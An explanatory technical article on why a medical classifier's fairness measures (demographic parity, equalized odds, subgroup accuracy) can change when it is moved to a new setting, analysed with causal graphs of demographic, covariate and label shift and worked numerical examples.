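# Why a classifier that is fair in one place or year may not be fair in another: diagnosis with causal models of dataset shift

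## Fairness measures, changing data and causal graphs

A classifier is a rule, usually learned from past records, that assigns cases to categories, such as photographs that show eczema or patients who will probably have a long stay in intensive care. Research on algorithmic fairness compares a classifier's results for different groups of people, such as women and men or the young and the old. Research on dataset shift studies what happens when a classifier is used on data that differ from the data used to build it. The two subjects overlap whenever a hospital or an agency adopts a classifier from elsewhere or keeps using an old one, because results that were equal across groups on the original data may be unequal on the new data.

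Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) studied such a case in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*. Their model identifies skin conditions from photographs and was trained on data from a teledermatology service (one that diagnoses skin conditions remotely) in two US states. On American cases not used to train it, the model was about equally accurate in every age group. That result alone cannot show whether the same would be true in Colombia. Answering that requires some account of how the two settings differ in patients' ages, how common each condition is, how people take the photographs, and how doctors reach a diagnosis.

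Developers build and first test a classifier in one setting, the source, and someone then moves it to another, the target, such as another country or the same hospital five years later. The variable A is a person's group, X is the features (such as an image or laboratory values), Y is the true outcome, and V is whichever of these variables the classifier takes as input, so its prediction is f(V). Fairness transfers when a chosen fairness measure has the same value in the source and the target. This does not guarantee that the classifier is fair, because one that is equally unfair in both settings also meets the definition.

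### Measures of fairness

Suppose a clinic uses a classifier to flag patients who may have a condition, and later learns who had it. The counts below are invented.

| | Younger patients | Older patients |
|---|---|---|
| Have the condition, flagged | 30 | 32 |
| Have the condition, not flagged | 10 | 8 |
| Do not have it, flagged | 16 | 12 |
| Do not have it, not flagged | 144 | 48 |
| Total | 200 | 100 |

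The demographic parity gap is the largest difference between groups in the rate of positive predictions:

max_a P(f(V)=1 | A=a) − min_a P(f(V)=1 | A=a)

The classifier flags 46 of the 200 younger patients (23%) and 44 of the 100 older ones (44%), so the gap is 21 percentage points. This calculation does not use the true outcome.

The equalized odds gap brings the outcome in. For each outcome y, one takes the difference between groups among people who share that outcome,

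d_y = max_a P(f(V)=1 | A=a, Y=y) − min_a P(f(V)=1 | A=a, Y=y),

and then averages the two differences: (d_1 + d_0)/2. Among patients who have the condition, the classifier flags 75% of the younger and 80% of the older, a difference of 5 points. Among those who do not have it, the rates are 10% and 20%, a difference of 10 points. The gap is therefore 7.5 points. This averaged version comes from the appendix of Schrouff and colleagues. Their main text prints another formula, which subtracts the smallest positive rate from the largest over all combinations of group and outcome. On the table above it would give 70 points, and a perfect classifier would score 100, so the averaged version is the sensible one to use.

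The subgroup accuracy gap is the largest difference in accuracy between any two groups:

max_a P(f(V)=Y | A=a) − min_a P(f(V)=Y | A=a)

The classifier is right about 174 of the 200 younger patients (87%) and 80 of the 100 older ones (80%), a gap of 7 points. For each of the three gaps, zero means equal treatment by that measure.

Many classifiers first produce a score R, an estimate of risk between 0 and 1, and flag everyone above a threshold. Another criterion, sufficiency, holds when the same score corresponds to the same risk in every group. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, describe it as equality of calibration curves, which plot the observed frequency of the outcome against the score. The clinic's flag, treated as a score with only two values, fails sufficiency because 65% of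 flagged younger patients have the condition, compared with 73% of flagged older ones. Among unflagged patients, the figures are 6% and 14%. When outcome rates differ between groups, these criteria generally conflict, so a model that predicts well for each group tends to satisfy sufficiency but violate both demographic parity and equalized odds.

All of these measures depend on the data as well as the classifier. Suppose the clinic lends its classifier to a town where 40% of younger patients have the condition instead of 20%, and the classifier still flags 75% of the younger patients who have it and 10% of those who do not. It now flags 36% of younger patients, so the demographic parity gap shrinks from 21 points to 8. Its accuracy for younger patients falls from 87% to 84%, which narrows the accuracy gap from 7 points to 4. The equalized odds gap stays at 7.5 points. The classifier itself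 is unchanged, and a different change in the data, such as one caused by a worse camera, could have affected a different set of measures. To predict how a measure will change, one has to write down which parts of the data changed and which did not.

### Causal graphs

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and no path along the arrows leads back to its starting point. One variable is a direct cause of another if forcing the first to take different values would change the likelihood of the second, with all else held constant. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, give the example of a radiologist who looks at a scan and decides whether to refer the patient for a biopsy. A different scan could have led to a different decision, but reversing the decision would not change the scan, so the scan is the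 cause. The parents of a variable U, written pa(U), are the nodes with arrows into U.

A simple graph for the skin-condition model has three arrows. Age and sex affect how common each condition is (A → Y) and how skin looks in a photograph (A → X), and the condition also affects how the skin looks (Y → X). An arrow out of A can represent something other than biology. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) describes a case in which unequal access to healthcare ties a patient's race to the prevalence of a disease, and another in which inconsistent referral policies mean that patients in different places have their ultrasound scans at different stages of illness. Pfohl and colleagues prefer not to call group membership a cause. They draw a double-headed arrow between A and the other variable to represent an unobserved common cause that is distributed differently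 across groups.

Given the graph, the joint probability of all the variables is a product with one factor for each variable, conditional on its parents:

P(U_1, …, U_n) = P(U_1 | pa(U_1)) × … × P(U_n | pa(U_n))

In the skin example this becomes

P(A, Y, X) = P(A) × P(Y | A) × P(X | A, Y).

Probability theory also permits other orders, such as starting from the image and working back to age. The causal order is special because each factor describes a separate mechanism, which can change while the others stay the same. For example, a new camera changes P(X | A, Y) but not the proportion of old people who have psoriasis.

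A causal graph is a set of assumptions, and the strongest are its missing arrows. A missing arrow rules out any direct effect between two variables, so any association between them must come through other variables, whereas an arrow only allows for an effect, which may be small. Data cannot always show where the arrows belong. Castro and colleagues point out that a statistician who had only scans and referral decisions would find it hard to tell which causes which. That knowledge comes from people who know how the records were produced.

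### Reading independence from a graph

Two variables are independent if learning one gives no information about the other, and conditionally independent given a third if this holds once the third is known. Conditional independence is written Y ⟂ S | X, read "Y is independent of S given X". The rule for reading such statements from a graph is called d-separation, and it builds on three small patterns.

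In a chain, one variable affects another through a third, as in hospital → age → image. If one hospital treats older patients than another, and hospital affects images only through age, then images differ between the hospitals overall but not among patients who are exactly 70. Knowing the middle variable, age, blocks the path from hospital to image.

With a common cause, as in grey hair ← age → heart attack, the arrows point outwards from the middle variable. People with grey hair have more heart attacks, but in this graph the association disappears among people of the same age. Here too, knowing the middle variable blocks the path.

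A common effect, or collider, behaves in the opposite way. The path through it is blocked by default, and conditioning on the effect, or on anything downstream of it, opens the path and creates a dependence between its causes. For example, two diseases strike independently, each affecting 10% of people, and a hospital admits everyone who has at least one of them. Of 1,000 people in the town, 10 have both diseases, 90 have only the first, 90 have only the second and 810 have neither. In the town, the second disease is equally common among people with and without the first. Among the hospital's 190 patients, 10 of the 100 with the first disease have the second, compared with all 90 of those without the first. The hospital's records therefore show a strong negative association between the two diseases, which statisticians call Berkson's paradox.

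The common effect is the least intuitive of the patterns, and much of the theory of fairness transfer depends on it. A classifier conditions on its input features. If an input is a common effect, conditioning on it can make its causes dependent even if they were independent before, so dropping an input sometimes does less harm than adding one.

A path is any sequence of arrows that connects two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A set of variables C blocks a path if the path contains a chain or common-cause node that is in C, or a collider that is not in C and has no descendant in C. If C blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are conditionally independent given C in any data that the graph correctly describes. The converse requires faithfulness, the assumption that the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies. Faithfulness would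 fail if, for example, the influences along two paths exactly cancelled. Anyone who infers from independence that an arrow is missing relies on this assumption.

### The environment as a variable

So far the graph describes one setting. In *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts*, Mooij, Magliacane and Claassen (2016) proposed a way to describe several at once, which they introduce with a drug trial. An analyst can keep separate lists of results for the drug and the placebo and check whether they differ. Or the analyst can merge the lists, add a column for the treatment each patient received, and check whether the result depends on that column. The two procedures are equivalent for the trial, but the second makes the treatment an ordinary variable in the graph, so all the tools for a single dataset, including d-separation, apply to pooled data from many contexts. The column could instead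 record the laboratory, the time of day or the patient population. Earlier work used several names for this idea, including "regime indicator" and "selection variable", and Castro and colleagues use a "domain indicator" for the same purpose in their graphs.

For fairness transfer a single extra column is enough. The environment variable S equals 0 for a record from the source and 1 for a record from the target, and the graph of A, X and Y with S added is the joint causal graph. An arrow from S to a variable U means that the mechanism of U may differ between the environments. The absence of an arrow means that it does not:

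P(U | pa(U), S=0) = P(U | pa(U), S=1)

S has an arrow to Y only if the distribution of Y given its parents changes, so a change in the overall rate of Y is not enough. In the clinic's table, 20% of younger and 40% of older patients have the condition. If the target has 100 younger and 200 older patients instead of 200 and 100, the overall rate rises from 27% to 33%. The rate within each age group stays the same, so S has an arrow only to A, and the overall rate of Y changes because the distribution of A does.

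S can also be part of a collider. Suppose the target clinic's camera makes every lesion look darker and the disease is equally common in both clinics. The image is then a common effect of the environment and the disease (S → X ← Y), which are independent of each other. They become dependent once the image is known. A dark lesion in a photograph from the source clinic suggests disease, but in a photograph from the target clinic the camera may explain the darkness. The same photograph therefore indicates different risks of disease in the two clinics.

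In most such graphs, no arrow leads into S. Mooij and colleagues list this as an optional assumption. It is easy to defend when the context is something like a patient's sex, but harder when earlier measurements helped to decide the context, as when a doctor examines a patient before choosing a treatment. A related complication is sample selection, in which a record's own values determine whether it enters the dataset. Castro and colleagues note that patients go for biopsy only if a lesion has raised suspicion, so a collection of biopsied lesions does not represent pigmented lesions in general. Where both the image and the disease influence inclusion, inclusion is a common effect of the two, and anyone who analyses only the included records has conditioned on it, perhaps without noticing. Pfohl and colleagues use S for this kind of inclusion, with arrows running into it, so a reader used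 to the other convention could misread their graphs.

### Kinds of shift

The arrows out of S give a vocabulary for the ways in which two settings can differ.

A demographic shift is a change in the mix of groups, drawn as an arrow from S to A. For example, the source hospital might serve a university and the target hospital a town of pensioners.

An arrow from S to X represents a covariate shift, a change in how the features arise given their causes. For example, the target clinic might photograph skin with a different camera or from a different angle, so the same condition on the same kind of patient yields a different image.

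An arrow from S to Y represents a label shift, a change in how outcomes arise or how people record them. The disease may actually be more common in the target among people of the same age and sex, or the target's doctors may use a different grading scale, so that the same patient would get a different diagnosis. Castro and colleagues call the first prevalence shift and the second annotation shift.

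Each of these is an exclusive shift if it occurs alone. A compound shift has several arrows at once. Schrouff and colleagues give the example of a new imaging device that produces images of a different quality. If some demographic groups get access to it sooner, and those groups are healthier or sicker than the rest, its arrival changes A, X and Y together. One unobserved factor, who gets the device, explains all three arrows. Castro and colleagues describe a similar mixture in brain imaging, where the data change from mostly older research patients in a high-resolution scanner to ordinary clinical patients in a weaker one.

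### Causal and anti-causal tasks

The consequences of an arrow from S depend on whether X causes Y or Y causes X. In a causal task, the classifier predicts an outcome from its causes. Many risk prediction problems are of this kind, such as predicting the risk of a heart attack from smoking and blood pressure. In an anti-causal task, the classifier predicts an outcome from its effects, as in many diagnosis problems, where it predicts a disease from its symptoms. The terms come from *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012), which uses handwritten digit recognition as its example of an anti-causal task, because the writer's intention to write a 7 causes the image and the classifier infers the intention from the image.

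The reason for the distinction is that a mechanism runs from cause to effect, and only in that direction can one expect it to stay put while the frequency of the cause changes. Suppose a visible sign appears in 80% of people with a disease and in 10% of people without it, everywhere. By Bayes' rule,

P(disease | sign) = 0.8p / (0.8p + 0.1(1 − p)),

where p is the prevalence. At a prevalence of 10% the sign implies a 47% chance of disease, and at 30% it implies a 77% chance. The mechanism P(X | Y) is fixed, and the quantity that the classifier must estimate, P(Y | X), has moved a long way. In a causal task the corresponding change is milder. If more people smoke in the target, but smoking does the same harm to each of them, then P(Y | X) is the same as before. Even so, Schölkopf and colleagues warn that a rule learned from limited data may fit well only where the source had many cases, and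 may do badly on the kinds of people who are common in the target and were rare in the source.

The causal direction between image and label depends on how the data were produced, so it can differ between two datasets that look alike. Castro and colleagues show this with skin lesions. If the label comes from a biopsy, the disease caused both the label and the lesion's appearance, and the task is anti-causal. If the label is a doctor's visual judgment of "benign" or "suspicious", the image caused the label, and the task is causal. Their test is to imagine that someone had digitally edited the image before it was labelled. If the label could then have been different, the image is the cause. The test is harder to apply in some cases, such as when the label comes from a radiologist's written report, because the radiologist may have seen the patient's blood tests as well as the image.

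### Narrower uses of the same words

Many papers define "covariate shift" and "label shift" more strictly, by also specifying what must stay the same. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definitions, in which covariate shift means that P(X) changes while P(Y | X) does not, and label shift means that P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) does not. It also defines conditional shift as a change in P(X | Y) and concept shift as a change in P(Y | X). These definitions don't include the group or the direction of cause, so the same arrow from S has different names in different tasks. The table shows which name applies to each arrow for people within one group, when that arrow is the only one from S.

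| Arrow from S | Causal task (X → Y) | Anti-causal task (Y → X) |
|---|---|---|
| To X | P(X) changes, P(Y given X) stays: "covariate shift" in the narrow sense | P(X given Y) changes: "conditional shift" |
| To Y | P(Y given X) changes: "concept shift" | P(Y) changes, P(X given Y) stays: "label shift" in the narrow sense |

A reader who applies the narrow meaning of covariate shift to a diagnostic task will therefore wrongly assume that P(Y | X) stays fixed. A new camera is a covariate shift in the broad sense, but it changes P(Y | X), as the dark-lesion example showed.

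Usage varies in other ways too. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) counts both a change in patient demographics and a change of scanner as covariate shift, whereas the joint causal graph would represent them with separate arrows, to A and to X respectively. Pfohl and colleagues apply "covariate shift" and "label shift" to differences between groups within one population. Their "label shift" describes, for example, two age groups at a single hospital with different rates of a disease that looks the same in both.

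## Which changes break which fairness measure

A joint causal graph shows which mechanisms may differ between the source and the target, and applying d-separation to the graph gives predictions about fairness measures. These predictions assume that the classifier is not retrained and its threshold does not change, so any change in a measure must come from the data.

### Conditions for a measure to keep its value

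*Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (Singh et al., 2021) gives conditions under which fairness measures and errors carry over to a new setting. Each condition requires independence from S. Schrouff and colleagues later adopted these conditions.

The demographic parity gap keeps its value if V ⟂ S | A. Under this condition, people in the same group have the same distribution of inputs in both settings. The prediction depends only on the inputs, so for every group a,

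P(f(V)=1 | A=a, S=0) = P(f(V)=1 | A=a, S=1).

If none of these rates changes, neither does the gap.

The equalized odds gap keeps its value if V ⟂ S | Y, A. The argument is the same, applied to people who share both a group and an outcome:

P(f(V)=1 | A=a, Y=y, S=0) = P(f(V)=1 | A=a, Y=y, S=1).

This is the group's true positive rate when y=1 (the share of members with the outcome whom the classifier flags) and its false positive rate when y=0 (the share flagged among members without the outcome).

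The last condition concerns errors. If Y ⟂ S | V, the inputs form a separating set, and the same input carries the same risk in both settings. The prediction f(v) for a given input v is fixed, so its chance of being wrong is the same too:

P(Y≠f(v) | V=v, S=0) = P(Y≠f(v) | V=v, S=1).

This does not fix a group's average accuracy. For a classifier whose inputs include A, that average is

P(f(V)=Y | A=a, S=s) = Σ_v P(V=v | A=a, S=s) × P(Y=f(v) | V=v, S=s).

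The condition fixes the second factor but not the first, which is how common each input is in the group. Suppose a classifier is wrong for 5% of older patients with clear test results and 40% of those with borderline results, in both settings. If 10% of older patients have borderline results in the source, its accuracy for them is 91.5%. If 50% do in the target, its accuracy there is 77.5%. If accuracy for younger patients stays at 91.5%, a gap of 14 points opens between the groups, even though the classifier is no worse on any given input. Singh and colleagues deal with this by reweighting the source records, counting each one more heavily if its inputs are more common in the target. This makes it possible to predict the new average accuracy but cannot prevent it from changing.

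The conditions also differ in the data needed to check them. For demographic parity, people's inputs and group membership in the target are enough. The other two conditions involve Y, so testing them requires labelled records from the target, as Singh and colleagues point out.

All three conditions are sufficient but not necessary. When one fails, the gap may not change, because the classifier may ignore the feature that changed or every group's rate may rise by the same amount. With three or more groups, a rate in the middle can change without affecting the largest or the smallest. The averaged equalized odds gap also stays the same if the difference in true positive rates grows by as much as the difference in false positive rates shrinks. Only a measurement in the target can therefore show whether a failed condition has changed the gap.

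### What each shift does

The simplest graph for a causal task has the arrows A → X, A → Y and X → Y. The simplest graph for an anti-causal task replaces X → Y with Y → X. For a classifier f(X), the demographic parity gap is safe if conditioning on A blocks every path between S and X, and the equalized odds gap is safe if conditioning on both A and Y does. The table applies these rules to each exclusive shift. Its last column covers the probability of error for people who share both X and A.

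| Task | Shift | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Subgroup accuracy gap | Error at each X and A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Demographic (S → A) | stays | stays | stays | stays |
| Causal | Covariate (S → X) | may change | may change | may change | stays |
| Causal | Label (S → Y) | stays | may change | may change | may change |
| Anti-causal | Demographic (S → A) | stays | stays | stays | stays |
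| Anti-causal | Covariate (S → X) | may change | may change | may change | may change |
| Anti-causal | Label (S → Y) | may change | stays | may change | may change |

**Demographic shift.** The only arrow out of S leads to A, so every path from S to X or Y passes through A and is blocked once A is known. Within each group, features and outcomes therefore have the same joint distribution in both settings. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, prove that any measure that compares groups and ignores their sizes then keeps its value, whatever the classifier. *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization* (2022) contains a narrower result, that an equalized odds gap of zero stays zero.

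A change in group proportions can greatly change the overall rate of positive predictions without changing the demographic parity gap. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that makes positive predictions for 80% of one group and 40% of another. As the second group grows from none of the population to all of it, the overall positive rate falls linearly from 80% to 40%, while the gap stays at 40 points.

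The protection covers only the groups whose mix has changed. *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) shows that when one attribute shifts, a fairness guarantee for a different attribute can fail. For example, a classifier might flag 10% of younger women and younger men, 50% of older women and 30% of older men in every setting. If half of each sex is older, it flags 30% of women and 20% of men, a gap of 10 points. In a town where 80% of each sex is older, it flags 42% of women and 26% of men, a gap of 16 points. Only the age mix has changed, and it changed equally for both sexes. In the graph, conditioning on sex leaves the path S → age → X open. The gaps among the four combinations of age and sex stay the same, so an auditor can avoid the problem by treating the combinations as the groups, although each group then has a smaller sample.

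**Covariate shift.** An arrow leads straight from S to X, and conditioning on other variables cannot block it. A new camera might affect all groups alike and leave both gaps unchanged, but we cannot infer this from the graph. Singh and colleagues use a small linear model to show how a gap can arise. In the target, a feature X shifts by γ for one of two groups and stays the same for the other. If the prediction is β0 + β1X + β2A, the gap between the groups' average predictions is |β1 + β2| in the source and |β1 + β1γ + β2| in the target. A developer who closes the source gap by setting β2 = −β1 gets a gap of |β1γ| in the target, and cannot estimate γ from any amount of source data.

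Under **label shift**, the result depends on whether the task is causal or anti-causal. In an anti-causal task, the path S → Y → X is a chain. It is open when one compares whole groups, so the demographic parity gap may change. Conditioning on Y blocks the path, so the equalized odds gap stays the same. In a causal task, Y is a common effect of S and X, so the path S → Y ← X is blocked unless one conditions on Y. The demographic parity gap therefore stays the same, while the equalized odds gap may change.

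In one example of the causal case, the label is a doctor's judgment of a photograph. Suppose a classifier flags 240 of 1,000 older patients, and doctors in the source judge 200 of the 1,000 lesions suspicious, including 160 that the classifier flagged. Doctors in the target see the same kind of photographs but are more cautious with older patients, so they judge another 120 lesions suspicious, none of which the classifier flagged. The classifier still flags 24% of older patients, but its true positive rate for them drops from 80% to 50% (160 of 320), and its false positive rate rises from 10% to 12% (80 of 680). If the rates for younger patients stay at 80% and 10%, the equalized odds gap goes from 0 to 16 points.

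Chen and colleagues use the narrower definition of label shift, also given in *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022), which holds P(X | Y, A) fixed. Label shift in this sense always preserves equalized odds, but that conclusion does not carry over to causal tasks.

**Compound shifts.** A gap is safe under a compound shift if it would be safe under each of the arrows out of S alone. Every path from S begins with one of these arrows, so adding another cannot open a path that starts with the first. In an anti-causal task, for example, equalized odds is guaranteed to carry over under a demographic shift combined with a label shift, but not if there is also a new camera.

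### Where the simple graphs fall short

The result for label shift in anti-causal tasks assumes that Y is the condition that produces the features, but a recorded diagnosis is not always the same as the disease. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 people in the source have a disease, and a classifier flags 160 of them and 80 of the 800 others. In the target, doctors overlook half of the cases, regardless of how the images look. The disease is as common as in the source and looks the same, so the classifier still flags 24% of people. But it flags 160 of the 900 people recorded as healthy, so its apparent false positive rate rises from 10% to 18%. The recorded diagnosis is a common effect of the disease and the environment, and conditioning on it opens a path from S to the image.

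Although prevalence shift and annotation shift share the arrow from S to Y, in an anti-causal task prevalence shift can break demographic parity but not equalized odds, while annotation shift does the reverse.

Many classifiers use both causes and effects of the outcome as inputs. In a flu example from Singh and colleagues, the inputs include exposure to the virus, a cause of flu, and body temperature, an effect. If flu becomes more common for reasons outside the graph (S → Y), temperatures rise within each group, so the demographic parity gap may change. Comparing only people who have flu opens the path S → Y ← exposure, so the equalized odds gap may also change. A classifier with mixed inputs thus has neither of the protections that the table lists for label shift.

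An unobserved common cause of X and Y has a similar effect. Singh and colleagues include one in their graph for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, because unrecorded factors affect both the diagnosis and the laboratory values. Under a label shift, conditioning on the diagnosis connects S to the laboratory values through these factors, so equalized odds may no longer hold after the shift.

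### A numerical example

Suppose a classifier for an anti-causal diagnostic task treats two groups, a and b, identically in the source. In each group 20% of people have the disease, and the classifier flags 80% of those who have it and 10% of those who do not. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, analyse this kind of task and write a group's positive rate as

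positive rate = prevalence × true positive rate + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate.

For both groups this gives 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24. Accuracy is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.88. All three gaps are zero. Group a stays the same in the target, and the table shows what happens if group b changes.

| Group b | Prevalence | True positive rate | Positive rate | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Accuracy gap |
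|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.88 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Target, more disease | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Target, worse measurement | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Target, both changes | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

When the disease becomes more common in group b, the classifier flags nearly twice as many of its members as before, and a demographic parity gap of 21 points appears. The equalized odds gap stays at zero because sick and healthy people in group b are each as likely to be flagged as before. Accuracy drops a little because the classifier errs more often on sick people than on healthy ones, and group b now has more sick people. Sufficiency held in the source but now fails, because 67% of flagged people in group a have the disease, compared with 89% in group b.

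The positive rate here is 0.1 + 0.7 × prevalence. The slope, 0.7, is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, so the demographic parity gap is more sensitive to prevalence when the classifier is better at telling sick people from healthy ones. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a classifier with any ability to tell them apart can satisfy demographic parity at two different sets of prevalences only if the shift changes both groups' positive rates by the same amount. In this example the slope is the same in both groups, so prevalence would have to change by the same number of percentage points in each.

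Demographic parity is not generally safe when prevalence changes by the same ratio in every group, although they say it is. If prevalence doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 in one group and from 0.4 to 0.8 in the other, the positive rate rises from 0.24 to 0.38 in the first group and from 0.38 to 0.66 in the second, so the gap doubles from 14 to 28 percentage points.

In simulated data, Asiaee and Aryan found that the equalized odds gap stayed at about 0.03 however much prevalence changed, while the demographic parity gap grew from nearly zero to more than 0.2. They also resampled US census records to set the prevalence in each of two groups. An unadjusted classifier had a demographic parity gap of 0.149 when the prevalences were 0.20 and 0.25, and 0.216 when they were 0.08 and 0.45. They built both datasets so that the distribution of features given outcome and group stayed the same, so the results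 confirm the algebra but are not evidence that this distribution stays the same when prevalence changes in real populations.

A change in measurement has a different effect. Suppose the device used in the target setting works less well on group b, so that the classifier correctly flags only 60% of the group's sick members and still wrongly flags 10% of its healthy ones. The change in device adds an arrow from S to X. The groups' true positive rates now differ by 20 points and their false positive rates are equal, so the equalized odds gap, which is the average of the two differences, is 10 points.

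If the disease has also become more common in group b, the worse device cuts the demographic parity gap from 21 points to 11. Someone who monitored only that measure would see an improvement, although the classifier now misses 200 of every 500 sick people in group b instead of 100.

### The table in Schrouff and colleagues' supplement

The supplement to Schrouff and colleagues' paper reviews the same shifts and appears to reach more pessimistic conclusions. Its table lists the inputs a classifier could use under each shift, according to the feature-selection method of Singh and colleagues, and for five of the eight shifts there are none. The table considers equalized odds for anti-causal tasks and demographic parity for causal ones, a pairing that comes from *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021). That paper studies classifiers whose predictions would be the same if a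 person had belonged to another group. Such a classifier satisfies demographic parity or equalized odds, depending on the causal structure of the task. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) likewise describes the appropriate criterion as depending on the graph that generated the data.

The table below checks each row by d-separation. "Compound" means that all three arrows are present.

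| Task and measure | Shift | Inputs listed by Schrouff and colleagues | Largest set with a stable gap and stable error | Does the gap of f(X) stay the same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal, equalized odds | Demographic | X | X and A | yes |
| | Covariate | A | A | not necessarily |
| | Label | none | none | yes |
| | Compound | none | none | not necessarily |
| Causal, demographic parity | Demographic | X and A | X and A | yes |
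| | Covariate | none | none | not necessarily |
| | Label | none | none | yes |
| | Compound | none | none | not necessarily |

Seven of the eight rows are correct. The exception is demographic shift in an anti-causal task, where the supplement lists only X. X is enough to preserve the equalized odds gap, but it does not make error stable, because the path S → A → Y stays open unless the classifier also takes A as an input. If the target population has more old people than the source and the disease is more common among them, the same image implies a higher risk in the target.

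The row for covariate shift in an anti-causal task is correct but of little practical use. A classifier that uses only A must give everyone in a group the same prediction. If it flags all of one group and none of the other, its equalized odds gap is 100 points in both the source and the target, which counts as perfect transfer.

The two label-shift rows explain most of the apparent disagreement with the earlier results. Singh and colleagues want a classifier that is both accurate and fair in the target, so their method requires both the error at each input and the fairness gap to be stable. An arrow from S to Y makes a stable error impossible for any set of inputs, because no feature can block the environment's direct effect on the outcome. The gap can still remain stable. In the numerical example, the equalized odds gap stayed at zero when prevalence rose, even though the same image then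 implied a higher risk of disease in group b. Schrouff and colleagues' table lists no inputs for that case, but someone who cares only about equalized odds could use X.

For covariate shift in a causal task, Y is independent of S given X and A (Y ⟂ S | X, A). In the text of the supplement, Schrouff and colleagues incorrectly write that Y and A are jointly independent of S given X. Because X is a common effect of A and S, conditioning on X makes A and S dependent, and Y then depends on S through the path S → X ← A → Y.

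Suppose half the people in each setting are young and half are old, and X is high blood pressure. In the source, 20% of the young and 60% of the old have high blood pressure. In the target, 60% of both groups do. Among people with high blood pressure, 10% of the young and 30% of the old develop heart disease in both settings. Old people make up 75% of those with high blood pressure in the source but 50% in the target, so the overall risk of heart disease among people with high blood pressure falls from 25% to 20%.

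The mistake matters when developers reweight source records to predict results in the target. The weights must take account of each person's group as well as their features, but Schrouff and colleagues' statement implies that the features of people in the target are enough to calculate them. A developer who reweighted by blood pressure alone would still expect a risk of 25%.

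## When a fairness gap does not show a worse model

We can use a joint causal graph to predict that a fairness gap may change when a classifier is used in a new place or year, but a changed gap does not by itself mean anyone is getting worse predictions. Pfohl and colleagues argue that even the best possible predictor usually performs unequally across groups whose data differ. More records or a better-fitted model would not remove such a gap.

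The best possible predictor, called Bayes-optimal, gives each person a score equal to the true probability of the outcome given the inputs. The score is R = P(Y=1 | X) if the inputs are the features alone, and R = P(Y=1 | X, A) if they also include the group. Pfohl and colleagues assume that predicting the recorded outcome as well as possible for every group also serves fairness. They consider this reasonable when people at higher risk benefit more from the treatment and there is enough of it for everyone who qualifies.

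### How groups can differ

In their graphs, the names of the shifts refer to differences between groups, not between environments.

| Difference between groups | Task | What differs | What is the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Causal | P(X) | P(Y given X) |
| Outcome shift | Causal | P(Y given X) | P(X) |
| Label shift | Anti-causal | P(Y) | P(X given Y) |
| Presentation shift | Anti-causal | P(X given Y) | P(Y) |
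| Complex shift | Either | Both of the above | Neither |

Their simulation settings let us calculate the size of the resulting gaps. For covariate shift, a single feature averages −2 in one group and 0 in the other, and the same feature value implies the same risk in both. The typical member of the first group has a 27% risk of the outcome, and the typical member of the second has a 50% risk. Outcomes are harder to predict when the risk is close to 50%, so even the optimal classifier classifies about 72% of the first group correctly and only 60% of the second.

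In the label shift example, the two groups are the same size and the condition looks the same in both, but half of one group has it, compared with a tenth of the other. The table compares two optimal classifiers that flag anyone with a score above 0.5.

| Inputs | Measure | Group with 50% prevalence | Group with 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | True positive rate | 72% | 72% |
| | False positive rate | 8% | 8% |
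| | Accuracy | 82% | 90% |
| X and A | True positive rate | 84% | 46% |
| | False positive rate | 16% | 2% |
| | Accuracy | 84% | 93% |

Adding group membership as an input makes the classifier more accurate for both groups but creates an equalized odds gap of 26 points. An auditor who looked only at that gap would reject the more accurate classifier.

The classifier that uses group membership is not clearly better for patients. Among 1,000 people in the low-prevalence group, 100 have the condition. This classifier finds 46 of them instead of 72, but raises 16 false alarms instead of 70. A threshold of 0.5 weights a missed case and a false alarm equally. If a missed case is much worse, the clinic should lower the threshold for everyone. Pfohl and colleagues saw the same pattern in their simulations, where sensitivity (the true positive rate) often rose as specificity (the share of healthy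 people left unflagged) fell, or the reverse. Net benefit, which weighs true positives against false positives at a stated ratio, improved. So the claim that nobody is worse off holds for group averages, given an agreed weighting of the two errors, but not for each person.

The smallest gap an optimal classifier can have also depends on the data. If the condition were equally common in both groups, the 26-point gap would vanish. A developer who fitted the best possible model in each of two towns could therefore report a large gap in one and none in the other.

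### Sufficiency and separation

Separation, written R ⟂ A | Y, extends equalized odds to scores. It holds if, among people with the same outcome Y, the score R has the same distribution in every group A. Sufficiency holds if a given score corresponds to the same risk in every group. Pfohl and colleagues work out when an optimal predictor must satisfy each of these criteria.

| Difference between groups | Sufficiency, input X | Sufficiency, inputs X and A | Separation, input X | Separation, inputs X and A |
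|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | yes | yes | no | no |
| Label shift | no | yes | yes | no |
| Outcome, presentation or complex shift | no | yes | no | no |

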